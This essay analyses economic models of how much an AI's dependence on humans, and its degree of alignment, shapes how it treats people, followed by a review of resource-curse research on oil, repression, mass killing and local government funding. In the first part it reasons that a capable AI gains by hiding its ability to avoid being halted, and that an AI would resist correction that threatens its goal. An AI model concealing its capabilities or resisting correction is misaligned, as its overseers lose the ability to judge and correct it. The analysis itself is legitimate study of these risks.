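An AI that cares somewhat about people can make them more likely to halt development that could have benefited both sides. Mohseni measures this care by alignment, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal. In a numerical example that varies later independence and bargaining power, people halt such development in 65 percent of cases if the AI's alignment is 0, 86 percent if it is 0.8, 43 percent if it is 0.99 and none if it is 0.998 or more. Halting is more common at 0.8 than at 0 because a fairly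 well-aligned AI offers people such good terms in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing development.

People also need to know how capable the AI has become. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by appearing weaker, as long as it doesn't give up too much to hide its ability and highly capable AIs are not too common. This is true whether or not it cares about people, so an AI that hides its ability isn't necessarily misaligned. If an AI does hide its ability, people could miss the moment to act.

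So far the model has treated humanity as one party. In practice the AI may need some people much more than others, and it may be able to choose among those it needs. If several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. For example, the AI could depend completely on electricians and still pay each of them very little if many of them competed for the work. A single group that controlled the supply of advanced chips would do much better.

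In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of the population controls something the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. For everyone else to stay better off, they need an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and of 0.96 when it is 0.9. Most of that gap comes from his assumption that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's values for those two parameters, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

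Average welfare could therefore be high even if most people are not doing well, and the majority's welfare would depend on how the elite treats them. Mohseni compares this to states that need little tax from their citizens, which tend to be less accountable to them. Others have developed this comparison as the "intelligence curse".

### Many AIs instead of one

A single AI ruler collects a share of everything people produce, but if many AIs compete, each may have much less reason to look after people. Mohseni shows that AIs bidding against each other for human partners would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ, where θ is the AIs' independence. If θ is 0.7, people can get at most 30 percent.

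Competition may also change which kinds of AI exist. Suppose AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and AIs that care about people leave 10 percent to them. An AI that leaves people nothing then grows faster, unless penalties take at least 10 percent of its resources on average. In Mohseni's model, people could impose such a penalty by catching these AIs half the time and taking a fifth of their resources when caught.

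Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study this kind of selection in detail. Each AI in their model belongs to a lineage, a family of systems that share a model and infrastructure, and lineages that copy themselves more successfully become more common. The AIs don't plan or bargain. An AI can use all its resources to make copies, or divert a fraction c of those resources to providing a service to humans. They call providing this service "aligned" behaviour, so the term describes an AI's actions rather than its goals.

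A lineage gains no advantage over others by helping humanity as a whole. If its help makes humanity richer or more numerous, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing, but only the helpful one gives anything up. Olson's small lobby had the same reason to ignore the common good.

Helping people gives a lineage of AIs an advantage if people reward the particular AIs that helped them. In the model, a failure sometimes hits every member of a lineage at once, because they all rely on the same model or infrastructure. People then restore some of the AIs, favoring those that have been useful. A lineage that never helped might have no survivors after a failure, however fast it had grown.

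Suppose that people always identify the helpful AIs correctly and offer no reward except restoration. Selection then favours the following share of aligned behaviour, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1:

p/c − (1 − p)·h

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and use, and h is the AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p is 0.02 and c is 0.10. An AI lineage that can't restore itself then behaves helpfully 20 percent of the time. When h is 0.10, the figure is about 10 percent. Helpful behaviour disappears once h reaches about 0.20, even though people are still five times as good at restoring AIs as the AIs are.

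The ratio can pass this threshold without any improvement in technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, each AI gets less of it as the number of AIs grows. If h starts at 0.03, a tenfold increase in the number of AIs raises h to 0.3, which is enough to end the helpful behaviour. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and people who skip it get most or all of the same benefits.

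In this model, AIs that depend completely on people can't drive them to extinction, even if the AIs do people more harm than good. As the human population shrinks, it becomes less able to restore AIs after failures. The AI population then collapses and does less harm, so the human population recovers. In one simulation, this cycle repeats. Dependence protects humanity here without giving any AI a reason for restraint, and many people could die before each recovery.

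AIs that can restore themselves might keep growing in number while people decline. Lo and Zhao simulated two histories with the same starting point, in which AIs could recover fairly well without help. In the first, five failures occurred during the first human generation. These slowed the AIs' growth and gave the human population time to grow. Human help then became worth more, and AIs behaved more helpfully. By the fourth generation, they were helpful enough to keep the human population growing. In the second history, only one failure occurred in the first generation, AIs multiplied too quickly, and the human population declined towards zero. Across 1,000 random histories, AIs became helpful enough to keep the human population growing within ten generations in 52 percent.

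Chance can decide the outcome in such a model, but the 52 percent depends on the chosen parameters and does not estimate real odds. Lo and Zhao assume that AIs that don't help people harm them, and do not derive this harm from a model of production or competition for resources. They also usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to what selection favours, but in their simulations the adjustment can take many human generations. An AI that could foresee the consequences might change its behaviour before selection acts.

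### Indifference or harm

Many of the harms in these models happen because people are useful or dangerous to their ruler. An AI that didn't depend on people and had nothing to fear from them would have neither reason to mistreat them.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposed giving AIs legal freedoms so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. According to Mohseni, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only to consume takes few resources, so an AI with limited wants would gain little by taking what they have.

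Mohseni agrees with part of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching anything people use, and it stops dealing with them, the relationship no longer benefits both sides, but people are as well off as they were before AI. They become worse off only if the AI also wants something they have. It could get this without attacking them, by paying more for land, energy and materials than people can afford, and an AI ruler could take these without paying.

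Mohseni doubts that giving AIs legal rights would prevent this. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain from continued trade. Mohseni replies that an AI would respect this arrangement only while trade was worth more to it than breaking the rules, and that an independent AI gains nothing from trading with people.

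Whether the AI would want people's land and energy depends on its goals. Mohseni's more pessimistic results rest on the premise that these goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people. This description fits an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but not one that wants to keep a single factory running, which would eventually have all the resources it can use.

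The premise greatly affects how much the AI must care about people. If a fully independent AI has all the bargaining power and people again need a third of the resources, then by Mohseni's formula the AI needs an alignment of about 0.48 at a capability of 1, 0.99 at 100, and 0.999 at 1,000. If resources in human hands became more productive at the same rate as the AI, so that people needed a smaller and smaller share, the required alignment would stay at about 0.48. The exact values depend on the units he uses, so only the trends are meaningful.

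One argument for the premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That makes it plausible that a powerful AI would find some use for what people have, but not that the value of each extra unit would grow without limit. Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false.

Mohseni's own model also supports a reply to him. If people need only a thousandth of all resources, the AI would increase its output by only about a thousandth by taking that share. A slight concern for people could outweigh this gain if the AI didn't value the gain too highly. The gain could also be outweighed if people were able to destroy a little more than a thousandth of the AI's output. Mohseni answers that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. People would then be safe from such an AI only if the damage they could do, or the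 AI's concern for them, kept up with its growth.

Even an AI with limited wants might not leave people alone. If people wanted to be able to correct it, it would have a reason to resist, because a correction might stop it from reaching its goal. Mohseni finds that the AI must then be at least partly aligned, whether or not its goals are insatiable, and that the more effective the corrections are, the more it must care about people to accept them.

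He also gives a historical example of what can happen to a partner that is no longer useful. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although nobody was hostile to them. The example supports his view that indifference can be dangerous, but the comparison with people is imperfect. Horses depended on their owners to breed and feed them, so their numbers fell when the owners stopped. People have children and grow food without an owner's permission, so an indifferent AI would threaten them mainly by taking the land and energy they need.

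## Cross-country studies of oil income, repression and neglect

Most cross-country studies of oil test whether it keeps countries from becoming democratic. Whether a country is democratic is only indirect evidence of how its rulers treat people, since a dictator can be generous and an elected government can neglect a minority. Fewer studies directly measure government violence, schooling or health, and they don't all support the pessimistic view that oil income leads rulers to repress or neglect their people.

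### Oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using 2,183 yearly observations. He used an existing 0-to-10 democracy score and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports (oil, gas and coal) as a percentage of GDP. He then tested whether fuel exports helped predict the democracy score five years later, accounting for the earlier score, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, the year, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

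An extra 10 percentage points of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.35 points lower. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP in the 1990s, which corresponds to a score 1.5 points lower. Other minerals, such as copper, had a somewhat larger effect for the same share of GDP.

A new oil field also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people, with an income of $1,720 per person, that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. The exports are worth $500 per person, or about 22.5 percent of the new GDP, and lower the predicted democracy score by 0.78 points. The higher income raises the score by 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. The loss would be 0.93 if the initial income were $800 per person, and only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

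This fits the cases of Norway and Britain, where oil did no visible harm to democracy. But the pattern follows largely from how he set up the equation, because 500 dollars is a smaller share of a rich country's GDP. The pattern therefore isn't separate evidence that rich countries are immune.

Unlike countries that exported more oil, those that exported more food were slightly more democratic. Other agricultural exports had no clear effect. Farming needs many workers for a given value of exports, so we would expect this pattern if rulers treat people better when they need their work. However, the money from farm exports goes mostly to private owners, while governments collect much of the money from oil. We can't tell from this result which of these differences matters.

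Ten of the fifteen countries most reliant on oil were in the Middle East or North Africa, so the region, rather than oil, might explain the apparent effect on democracy. When Ross allowed that region and sub-Saharan Africa to be less democratic for reasons other than oil, his estimate of the oil effect fell by about 40 percent. It fell by about 60 percent when he singled out the Arabian Peninsula instead of the whole Middle East. Both estimates were still statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce estimates so large. But oil reliance and location on the Arabian Peninsula overlap so much that the data can hardly separate their effects.

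He also tested whether taxes explain the effect. If oil governments escape demands for a say in politics because they tax people less, the oil effect should shrink once the calculation includes taxes. In data from 104 countries, governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and including these taxes reduced the oil effect by 17 percent. But the link between taxes and democracy faded when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. Including government spending reduced the oil effect by only 7 percent. The two best-known explanations therefore seem to account for only a small part of the effect. He describes his tests of causes as suggestive rather than conclusive.

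### Comparing countries with their own past

A more serious problem appears in a footnote in Ross's paper. Countries differ in many ways that no list of control variables captures, such as how a colonial power governed them. When Ross used fixed effects, a method that accounts for lasting differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant.

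Suppose oil exports make up about 50 percent of GDP in a country that has always been a dictatorship and about 5 percent in one that has always been a democracy. Comparing the two countries links oil to dictatorship, but a comparison within each country over time finds no link, because neither regime ever changes. Finding no link is correct if some older difference explains both the dictatorship and the reliance on oil, but wrong if oil kept the dictator in power all along. Many exporters already had oil when Ross's data began in 1971, so his footnote casts doubt on the oil effect without showing that it is absent.

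The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this in 2011 by using much longer records, some going back to 1800, which let them observe countries both before and after they came to rely on resources. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their reliance grew, or that they fell behind similar countries without resource wealth. Some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

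Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the long records mix two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments took over the industry and prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after these changes.

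Their explanation makes sense, because the theory of the rentier state is about money that reaches the ruler, not oil in the ground. But at about the same time, in the mid-1970s, democracy began to spread through southern Europe, Latin America and later eastern Europe. Before then, fewer dictatorships anywhere were becoming democracies, so there were fewer transitions for oil money to prevent. It might have had the same effect earlier if rulers had faced the same pressure to democratize.

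In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner also consider whether the political curse exists only after the price rise of the 1970s, or only in certain places. They point out that resource revenue helped the United States and Canada industrialize while both stayed democratic. Oil also arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was still associated with less democracy overall, though the strength of the association varied between regions. Combining studies reduces the influence of chance, but it does much less to correct a bias that the studies share, and many of these studies compare countries in roughly the way Ross did.

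### Repression

A ruler who wants to prevent democracy can pay people to stay quiet or frighten them. Ross looked for evidence of intimidation in military budgets between 1985 and 1995. Countries with more fuel exports spent a larger share of their income on the military, but countries with more mineral exports spent a smaller share. Neither group had an unusually large number of soldiers relative to its labour force. Controlling for military spending reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 6 percent, while controlling for the number of soldiers raised it by 7 percent.

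High military spending is weak evidence of repression, because military budgets also pay for defence against neighbours and may not include the police who arrest and torture dissidents. He did check whether ethnic tension explained oil governments' high spending, and found no sign that it did.

In 2013, Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young studied repression more directly by looking at personal integrity rights, which protect people from torture, political imprisonment, disappearance and killing by the state. Like Olson, they reasoned that a government loses revenue when it terrorizes the people it taxes, and that this loss matters less if the government gets its revenue from oil.

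The study used an ordered logit model, which estimates how likely a country is to be at each level of a ranked scale. This model is useful because the step from no political prisoners to a few may not be the same size as the step from many to very many. Governments with other sources of revenue were more likely to use widespread repression.

That finding supports the pessimistic view more directly than any evidence about democracy does. But it fits two explanations. Oil may make people's work less important to the ruler, as DeMeritt and Young argue, or it may make power more valuable and so give him more reason to crush opponents, as in the models of revolt. Only the first explanation would apply to an AI ruler that nobody could overthrow.

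Records of abuse also miss some of what people suffer. A government that everyone fears may rarely need to shoot at protesters because no one protests, so the country can look less repressive than one where people still dare to.

### When a ruling group gains by killing

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models both civil conflict and the decision to kill a large part of a rival group. It is especially relevant here because the productivity of labour is a direct factor in that decision.

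They predict that mass killings are most likely in countries where resource rents are large, labour is not very productive, society is polarized (roughly, divided into a few large opposing groups), and institutions limit how unequally the group in power can share out the rents.

The last condition is surprising because a rule that makes rulers share can be dangerous, even though it sounds like a protection. An invented example, much simpler than Esteban and colleagues' model, shows why. Suppose a country has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 in a rival group. It receives a rent of 1,000, and a constitution or peace agreement requires an equal share for everyone, so each person gets 10. The ruling group also collects a tax of 8 from each member of the rival group.

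The ruling group then receives 600 in rent and 320 in tax, or 920 in total. If it killed the rival group, it would lose the tax but keep the whole rent of 1,000, a gain of 80. If the rival group were more productive and each member paid 12 in tax, the ruling group would receive 600 in rent and 480 in tax, or 1,080, and would lose 80 by killing them. The break-even tax is 10 per member, the same as each person's share of the rent.

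| Rent | What each rival receives | Tax per rival at which killing stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | An equal share (10) | 10 |
| 2,000 | An equal share (20) | 20 |
| 1,000 | Half an equal share (5) | 5 |
| 1,000 | Nothing | 0 |

In the earlier models, adding a fixed rent did not change how a secure ruler treated taxpayers. Here it matters a great deal, because every living person has a claim to part of the rent. If the rivals had no claim, the ruling group would gain nothing by killing them and would lose the taxes they pay.

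The ruling group might also gain from killing everyone in the rival group, even though it would lose by killing only some of them. If it killed 20 of the 40 rivals in the first example, each survivor's share of the rent would rise to 12.5, but part of that benefit would go to the surviving rivals. The ruling group would receive 750 in rent and only 160 in tax, a total of 910, which is less than the 920 it started with.

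Polarization matters because a larger rival group has a larger claim, though it is also more able to fight back. If the rival group had only 2 members out of 100, killing them would gain the ruling group 4 instead of 80, probably too little to justify the effort. The example leaves out the cost of fighting, the risk that other countries intervene, and any moral reluctance to kill, all of which would raise the gain that rulers need before they choose to kill.

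Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data about countries and, separately, about ethnic groups. Both analyses confirmed the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds, and of other main factors in the model. The data on ethnic groups are particularly useful because groups in the same country live under the same government, so a brutal government can't by itself explain why one group becomes a target and another does not.

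The effect of labour productivity on mass killing is hard to isolate. Countries where people produce little are usually poor, with weak courts, and may already be at war. Any of these could make mass killing more likely, even if rulers never considered what their victims produced. Mass killings are also rare, so a few cases can strongly influence the result.

In 2019, William O'Brochta combined 69 studies of natural resources and conflict and found no overall relationship between the two. This is compatible with the model, which predicts killing only when several conditions occur together.

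This research comes closest to the question about AI because it treats people's output as a reason to keep them alive. But the rulers in the model kill partly because they would otherwise have to share. An AI ruler that nobody could force to share would not have that motive, though it could have a similar one if people used land or energy that it wanted.

### Schools and health

If rulers with oil income neglect people whose work they don't need, schools and hospitals in oil countries should be worse than elsewhere. In 2001, Thorvaldur Gylfason reported a similar pattern for schools. Countries where natural resources made up a larger share of national wealth spent less of their income on education, and fewer of their teenagers attended secondary school.

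In 2006, however, Jean-Philippe Stijns found that schooling tended to be better in countries with more mineral wealth per person. Both results can be correct, because resources can make up a large share of a country's wealth either when it has a lot of them or when it has little else. Gylfason's measure of natural wealth included farmland as well as oil, so a poor farming country could score high on it. The rulers of such a country depend heavily on their people's work, so his result is weak evidence that rulers neglect people they don't need.

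Research on health is also more encouraging than the theory implies. In a 2013 cross-country study, Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui found no robust evidence that oil slowed economic growth, and found that health improved more in countries with more oil.

Ross also examined whether poor education or health, including schooling and life expectancy, could explain why oil countries were less democratic, and found no evidence that either did. He was not testing whether oil governments neglect their people, and his data on secondary schools covered only 48 countries. He suggested that these governments might spend generously on education and health while also using their money to quiet dissent, which is close to what Beblawi had described in the Gulf.

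Whether we call an oil government neglectful depends partly on which countries we compare it with. Suppose a country with an income of 2,000 dollars per person discovers oil, and its income rises to 10,000 dollars while life expectancy rises from 55 to 62. In similar countries without oil, life expectancy is 55 at the lower income and 70 at the higher one. People in the oil country now live 7 years longer than people in the poorer countries, but 8 years less than people in equally rich ones.

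Both comparisons are fair. The first, which is closer to what studies measure when they don't control for present income, suggests that people are better off because their ruler found oil. The second, which is closer to what studies measure when they do, suggests that he does less for them than he could afford, perhaps because he doesn't need their work. So a finding that oil is good for health does not rule out neglect, although it counts against the claim that oil money makes rulers leave people to die.

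More money for schools doesn't guarantee better schools. A government may spend it on buildings in the capital, or on jobs for people whose loyalty it wants. An oil government can therefore look more caring in studies of spending than in studies of what children learn.

### What oil figures measure

Almost all of these studies use oil figures as an imperfect proxy for a ruler's independence from his people.

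How much oil a country produces depends on its politics as well as its geology, which could bias these studies in either direction. Companies may avoid exploring and drilling where the government might seize their wells, which would make well-governed countries look richer in oil than they are by nature. But a dictator who fears losing power may pump oil as fast as he can, which would make badly governed countries look richer in oil.

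Measuring oil as a share of GDP creates another problem, because bad government can raise the share even if oil production doesn't change. Suppose two countries each export 500 dollars of oil per person. In one, the rest of the economy produces 4,500 dollars per person, so oil is 10 percent of GDP. In the other, a dictator has ruined the rest of the economy, which now produces only 500 dollars per person, so oil is 50 percent. Ross's equation would attribute a difference of about 1.4 points in their democracy scores to oil, although both countries have the same amount of it. He measured oil five years before democracy to reduce this problem, but that doesn't help if the dictator has been in power for thirty years.

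Oil income per person avoids this difficulty, but it is closer to a measure of what a ruler can afford to do with oil money than of how much he depends on it. The share of GDP is a closer measure of dependence. In Ross's table, fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP in Nigeria and 46 percent in Kuwait, but Kuwait had far more oil money for each citizen and could buy much more health care or loyalty.

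Missing data may also affect the results. Ross had scores for 158 countries but could use only 113, because figures for the others were incomplete. When he added measures such as taxes or schooling, the sample shrank further and became richer, more Western and more democratic. The governments that treat people worst may be the least likely to publish reliable statistics.

Few of these studies measure how much a ruler depends on labour. A direct measure would be the income he would lose if his people stopped working. The comparison between oil and farm exports gives some indirect evidence about labour, and the model of mass killing includes it explicitly, but most of the other research is about where government revenue comes from. Even a government that gets nearly all its revenue from oil needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, so it depends on people more than its tax receipts suggest. A government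 can also collect a lot of tax without depending on many workers, if the tax comes from the profits of a few large companies.

The best-supported conclusion is that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's figures on individual leaders support this, although the longer historical record makes it doubtful that the pattern holds generally. The evidence moderately supports a link between oil and repression, including mass killing in divided societies, but offers much less support for the idea that rulers become violent because they no longer need people's work. The claim that oil-funded rulers generally neglect their people has the least support. Oil governments have often provided schools and health care for people whose work contributed little to government revenue, though perhaps less than they could have afforded.

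## Natural and field experiments on how governments are funded

Oil countries differ from other countries in many ways, so the effect of oil money is hard to isolate. Some researchers have instead compared villages or towns within one country, where revenue changed for reasons that local rulers didn't control. The research in eastern Congo tests whether armed groups protect people when they can profit from what those people produce. Most of the research elsewhere tests whether people hold a government to account when they pay for it. The evidence from Congo is more relevant to an AI ruler, because nobody could hold one to account.

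### Armed groups in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) is the closest real test of Olson's theory. Since the 1990s, the central government has lost direct control of large areas of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Militias, rebels from outside the area and criminal units of the national army have taxed people there, and some resemble small governments. In 2017 one group, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

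Because nobody had kept statistics on such groups, a team of ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village. They trained elders and people involved in mining to compile a history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and compared the accounts. People may have misremembered what happened ten years earlier, but their errors could produce the study's results only if they followed world mineral prices, and did so differently in places with different minerals.

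Two price rises made the test possible. In 2000 the price of coltan, an ore used in Sony's new PlayStation 2, rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram as electronics suppliers rushed to buy it, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012.

Coltan is much easier to tax than gold. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of it a day, and porters carry it along the roads in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can stop them at a roadblock and take a share. A miner's daily output of gold weighs between 1 and 10 grams, and miners hide it, sometimes by swallowing it.

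Suppose that guarding a mine costs an armed group 100 a day and that the group can take a tenth of the output. If a day's output is worth 500, the group collects 50 and has no reason to stay. If the price rises sixfold, it collects 300 and can pay for the guards. If the group can't find the output, a higher price gives it no reason to guard the mine.

Sánchez de la Sierra compared changes in places that had each mineral with changes in other places as prices moved. Estimates in a 2018 manuscript of the paper imply that a sixfold price rise changes the chance of each outcome by roughly the following number of percentage points.

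| | Coltan price | Gold price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An armed group controls the mine | +13 | No clear change |
| An armed group provides security at the mine | +11 | No clear change |
| An armed group controls the village | No clear change | +22 |
| An armed group provides security in the village | No clear change | +27 |
| The village has a tax administration | −14 | +16 |
| The village has a court | −14 | +13 |

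The groups settled where they could collect taxes. To tax coltan, they settled at the mines, especially those near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out. Where miners dug gold, the groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money from it, and taxed the food markets there. This fits Olson's account well, except that productive people attract a protector only if he can find and take part of what they produce.

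Coltan areas also attracted attackers. In 2000 the share of them attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. These groups were still fighting over who would collect taxes, unlike Olson's secure ruler, who has already defeated his rivals.

The last two rows of the table compare each armed group with itself over time, because different groups govern in different ways. When coltan became more valuable, groups closed tax offices and courts in the villages near coltan mines. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that they moved their limited resources to the roadblocks, where a simple tax now brought in more. This resembles the neglect that rentier state theory predicts. In McGuire and Olson's model, by contrast, the ruler receives a fixed rent without taking any resources away from governing.

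A higher mineral price makes both the ore and the miners' work more valuable, so we can't tell from the study whether the groups were protecting the ore or the work. The groups needed the miners because people dug the ore with very little equipment. If the groups had owned excavators, they might have guarded the mines just as carefully but driven the miners away.

After the price of coltan collapsed, the groups' presence at coltan mines took three to six years to fall to the level in other areas. Traders expected the price to recover and kept stockpiling ore, which held up the local price, but Sánchez de la Sierra's analysis suggests that this doesn't explain why the groups stayed.

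### What happened to the villagers

Sánchez de la Sierra measured how villagers were doing with an index that combined cattle purchases, weddings (which are costly there because of the bride price) and the number of people moving in. Compared with villages that no group controlled, the index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under army units. It was no higher under rebels from outside the area.

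These differences could arise because some groups choose villages that are already getting richer. He therefore also used a 2003 peace agreement, which led many groups to withdraw for reasons that had little to do with any particular village. With this method, he estimated that militias raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, and he again found no clear effect from outside rebels. But the war was ending at the same time. Villages under militias had been better off during the fighting, and the others caught up afterwards, so militias may have helped mainly by keeping other armed groups away.

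In his model, a group does more for villagers if it cares about their welfare. This plausibly explains why militias did better than outsiders, but the details don't fit the explanation well. The benefit came from regional militias, which only 20 percent of households considered legitimate, hardly more than the 17 percent for outside rebels. Village militias, which villagers formed themselves, had no clear effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone.

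The outside rebels are the best match for Olson's purely selfish ruler. They provided security at the mines in 62 percent of the years they were in control, as often as the regional militias did. Yet villagers were no better off for having them, so a ruler can protect people and still take everything they gain from the protection.

### When the groups could no longer tax

By 2009, armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting some remote villages. An international military operation then permanently prevented them from taxing some of these villages. Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found in *On the Ends of the State* that the groups then began violently robbing those villages. A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, concludes that the government had unintentionally encouraged the armed groups to plunder its citizens.

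This is stronger evidence about the ruler's motive than the price rises, because the groups and the villages stayed the same and only the prospect of future taxes disappeared. In Thompson's model, taxing was now worth nothing, so the groups took what they could at once. Some of the violence may have had other motives, such as punishing villagers for helping the army, but the overall pattern is what Olson would have expected.

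The rebels lost their stake because they could no longer collect from the villagers, who were still productive. An AI ruler could still collect, but would lose its stake because it had less need for what people produced. The comparison holds only if people still have something the ruler wants, as the villagers did.

### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Studies of Brazilian municipalities are mostly about the other part of the argument, that officials govern badly when their money doesn't come from the people they govern. In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) compared municipalities with different amounts of oil. The oil company Petrobras pays royalties on what it extracts, and part of the money goes to local governments. Caselli and Michaels found that offshore oil had no effect on the rest of the local economy, so any change in a municipality with offshore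 oil probably came from the royalties.

Oil-rich municipalities received more revenue and reported spending more on public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure and household incomes improved less than the reported spending would suggest, if at all. In an earlier version of the study, Caselli and Michaels used news reports and federal police data to look for the missing money, and found more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very large. Rich towns may attract more journalists and police, so the allegations are only indirect evidence of theft.

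*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) found a similar problem with money unrelated to oil. Brazil's federal government gives municipalities more money once their population passes certain thresholds. Towns just above a threshold therefore receive more than towns just below it, although the two groups are otherwise much alike. Comparing these groups showed that larger transfers increased observed corruption and reduced the average education of candidates for mayor.

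The finding about candidates suggests that outside money may affect who wants to govern as well as how they behave in office. This has no obvious counterpart for an AI ruler, which would not have to win an election. Since these transfers come from the federal government, the trouble with oil money may come less from oil itself than from local people not feeling that they have paid.

### Royalties and property taxes in Colombia

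Towns might waste extra money wherever it came from. To rule this out, we need to compare outside money with extra tax revenue, which is difficult because a town that raises taxes may be changing in other ways too. Despite this difficulty, *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compares the two using data on 969 Colombian municipalities from 2005 to 2011.

Colombian property tax depends on the values in an official register. A national agency is supposed to update each town's register every five years, but urban updates came more than eleven years apart on average. Tax revenue jumped after an update. The timing of updates depended mostly on the agency. Martínez checked whether it was related to thirty local characteristics, including crime, other revenue and the mayor's party, and only one was. For oil royalties, he used changes in the world price of oil, which Colombia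 is too small to influence.

He then compared what each kind of money did for schools, health and water. The law gave royalties an advantage, because towns had to spend at least 75 percent of them on these services until they met certain targets, and most towns had not met the targets. Towns had to pass 15 to 25 percent of their property tax to an environmental agency, but could spend the rest as they liked. Even so, extra property tax raised school enrolment, improved water quality and made it more likely that all poor residents had health insurance. These effects were at least ten times as large as those of the same amount of royalties, which were close to zero. The oil towns still showed no improvement after seven years, so the royalties were apparently not going into large projects that took longer to finish.

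Pressure from residents is a more likely explanation for this than Olson's theory. A town that taxes property collects more when property becomes more valuable, but Colombian mayors had only a small stake in their town's prosperity because they served four years and couldn't run for re-election. A mayor who made the town a better place to live would usually have left office before the register recorded the higher values.

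Martínez found some direct evidence of such pressure. Extra royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor, find him guilty and remove him from office. Extra property tax seemed to make this less likely and to increase protests about public services, while royalties seemed to reduce them. In the 2016 version, however, the differences between the effects of taxes and royalties on prosecutions and protests were not statistically significant. The published version, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2025), reports more firmly that tax revenue reduces prosecutions of mayors.

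Studies of other countries have had mixed results. According to Martínez, Lucie Gadenne found that Brazilian municipalities improved their school buildings after joining a programme to modernize tax collection, while larger transfers had no effect. But Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues found that in Norway, income from hydropower lowered the efficiency of local spending by less than other revenue did. Norwegian voters may watch their councils closely wherever the money comes from.

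Colombia's 2012 change in how it shared out royalties also offers a test of whether governments with outside money tax their people less. Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, found that municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax, while those that lost royalties collected more, though not enough to make up the loss.

Some towns collect less tax when they receive royalties, whereas McGuire and Olson's ruler takes as much tax as he can regardless of his other income. The towns probably collect less because taxes anger voters, which an AI ruler would not need to worry about.

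None of these mayors was a ruler in Olson's sense. They answered to courts, voters and national agencies, and every town still needed teachers, clerks and builders, however large its royalties. Property tax also averaged only about 4 percent of municipal revenue, so doubling it would have changed a town's finances only slightly. The studies show how officials behave when a little more or less of their revenue comes from residents, and we can't safely extend that to a ruler that needs nothing from its residents.

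### How taxpayers respond

Two experiments directly tested how citizens respond to the source of their government's money. In 2013 the political scientist Laura Paler published one involving more than 1,800 people in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. As part of a public awareness campaign, she led some participants, chosen at random, to think of the district's budget as their own tax money, and others to think of it as a windfall from outside. She also gave some participants more information about how the government spent the money.

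People who thought about taxes became more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent. Thinking about windfalls had no comparable effect, but more information about spending made people in the windfall group more active too. The same information had no further effect on people already thinking about their taxes. Citizens of an oil state may therefore be politically inactive partly because they don't know how their government spends the money, which is easier to change than where the money comes from. The experiment changed only how people thought about the budget, not what they paid.

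In an experiment Jonathan Weigel published in 2020, the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent property tax collectors to some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. Most residents had never paid a formal tax. Just over a tenth of owners paid in the neighbourhoods with collectors, and almost nobody paid in the rest. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work.

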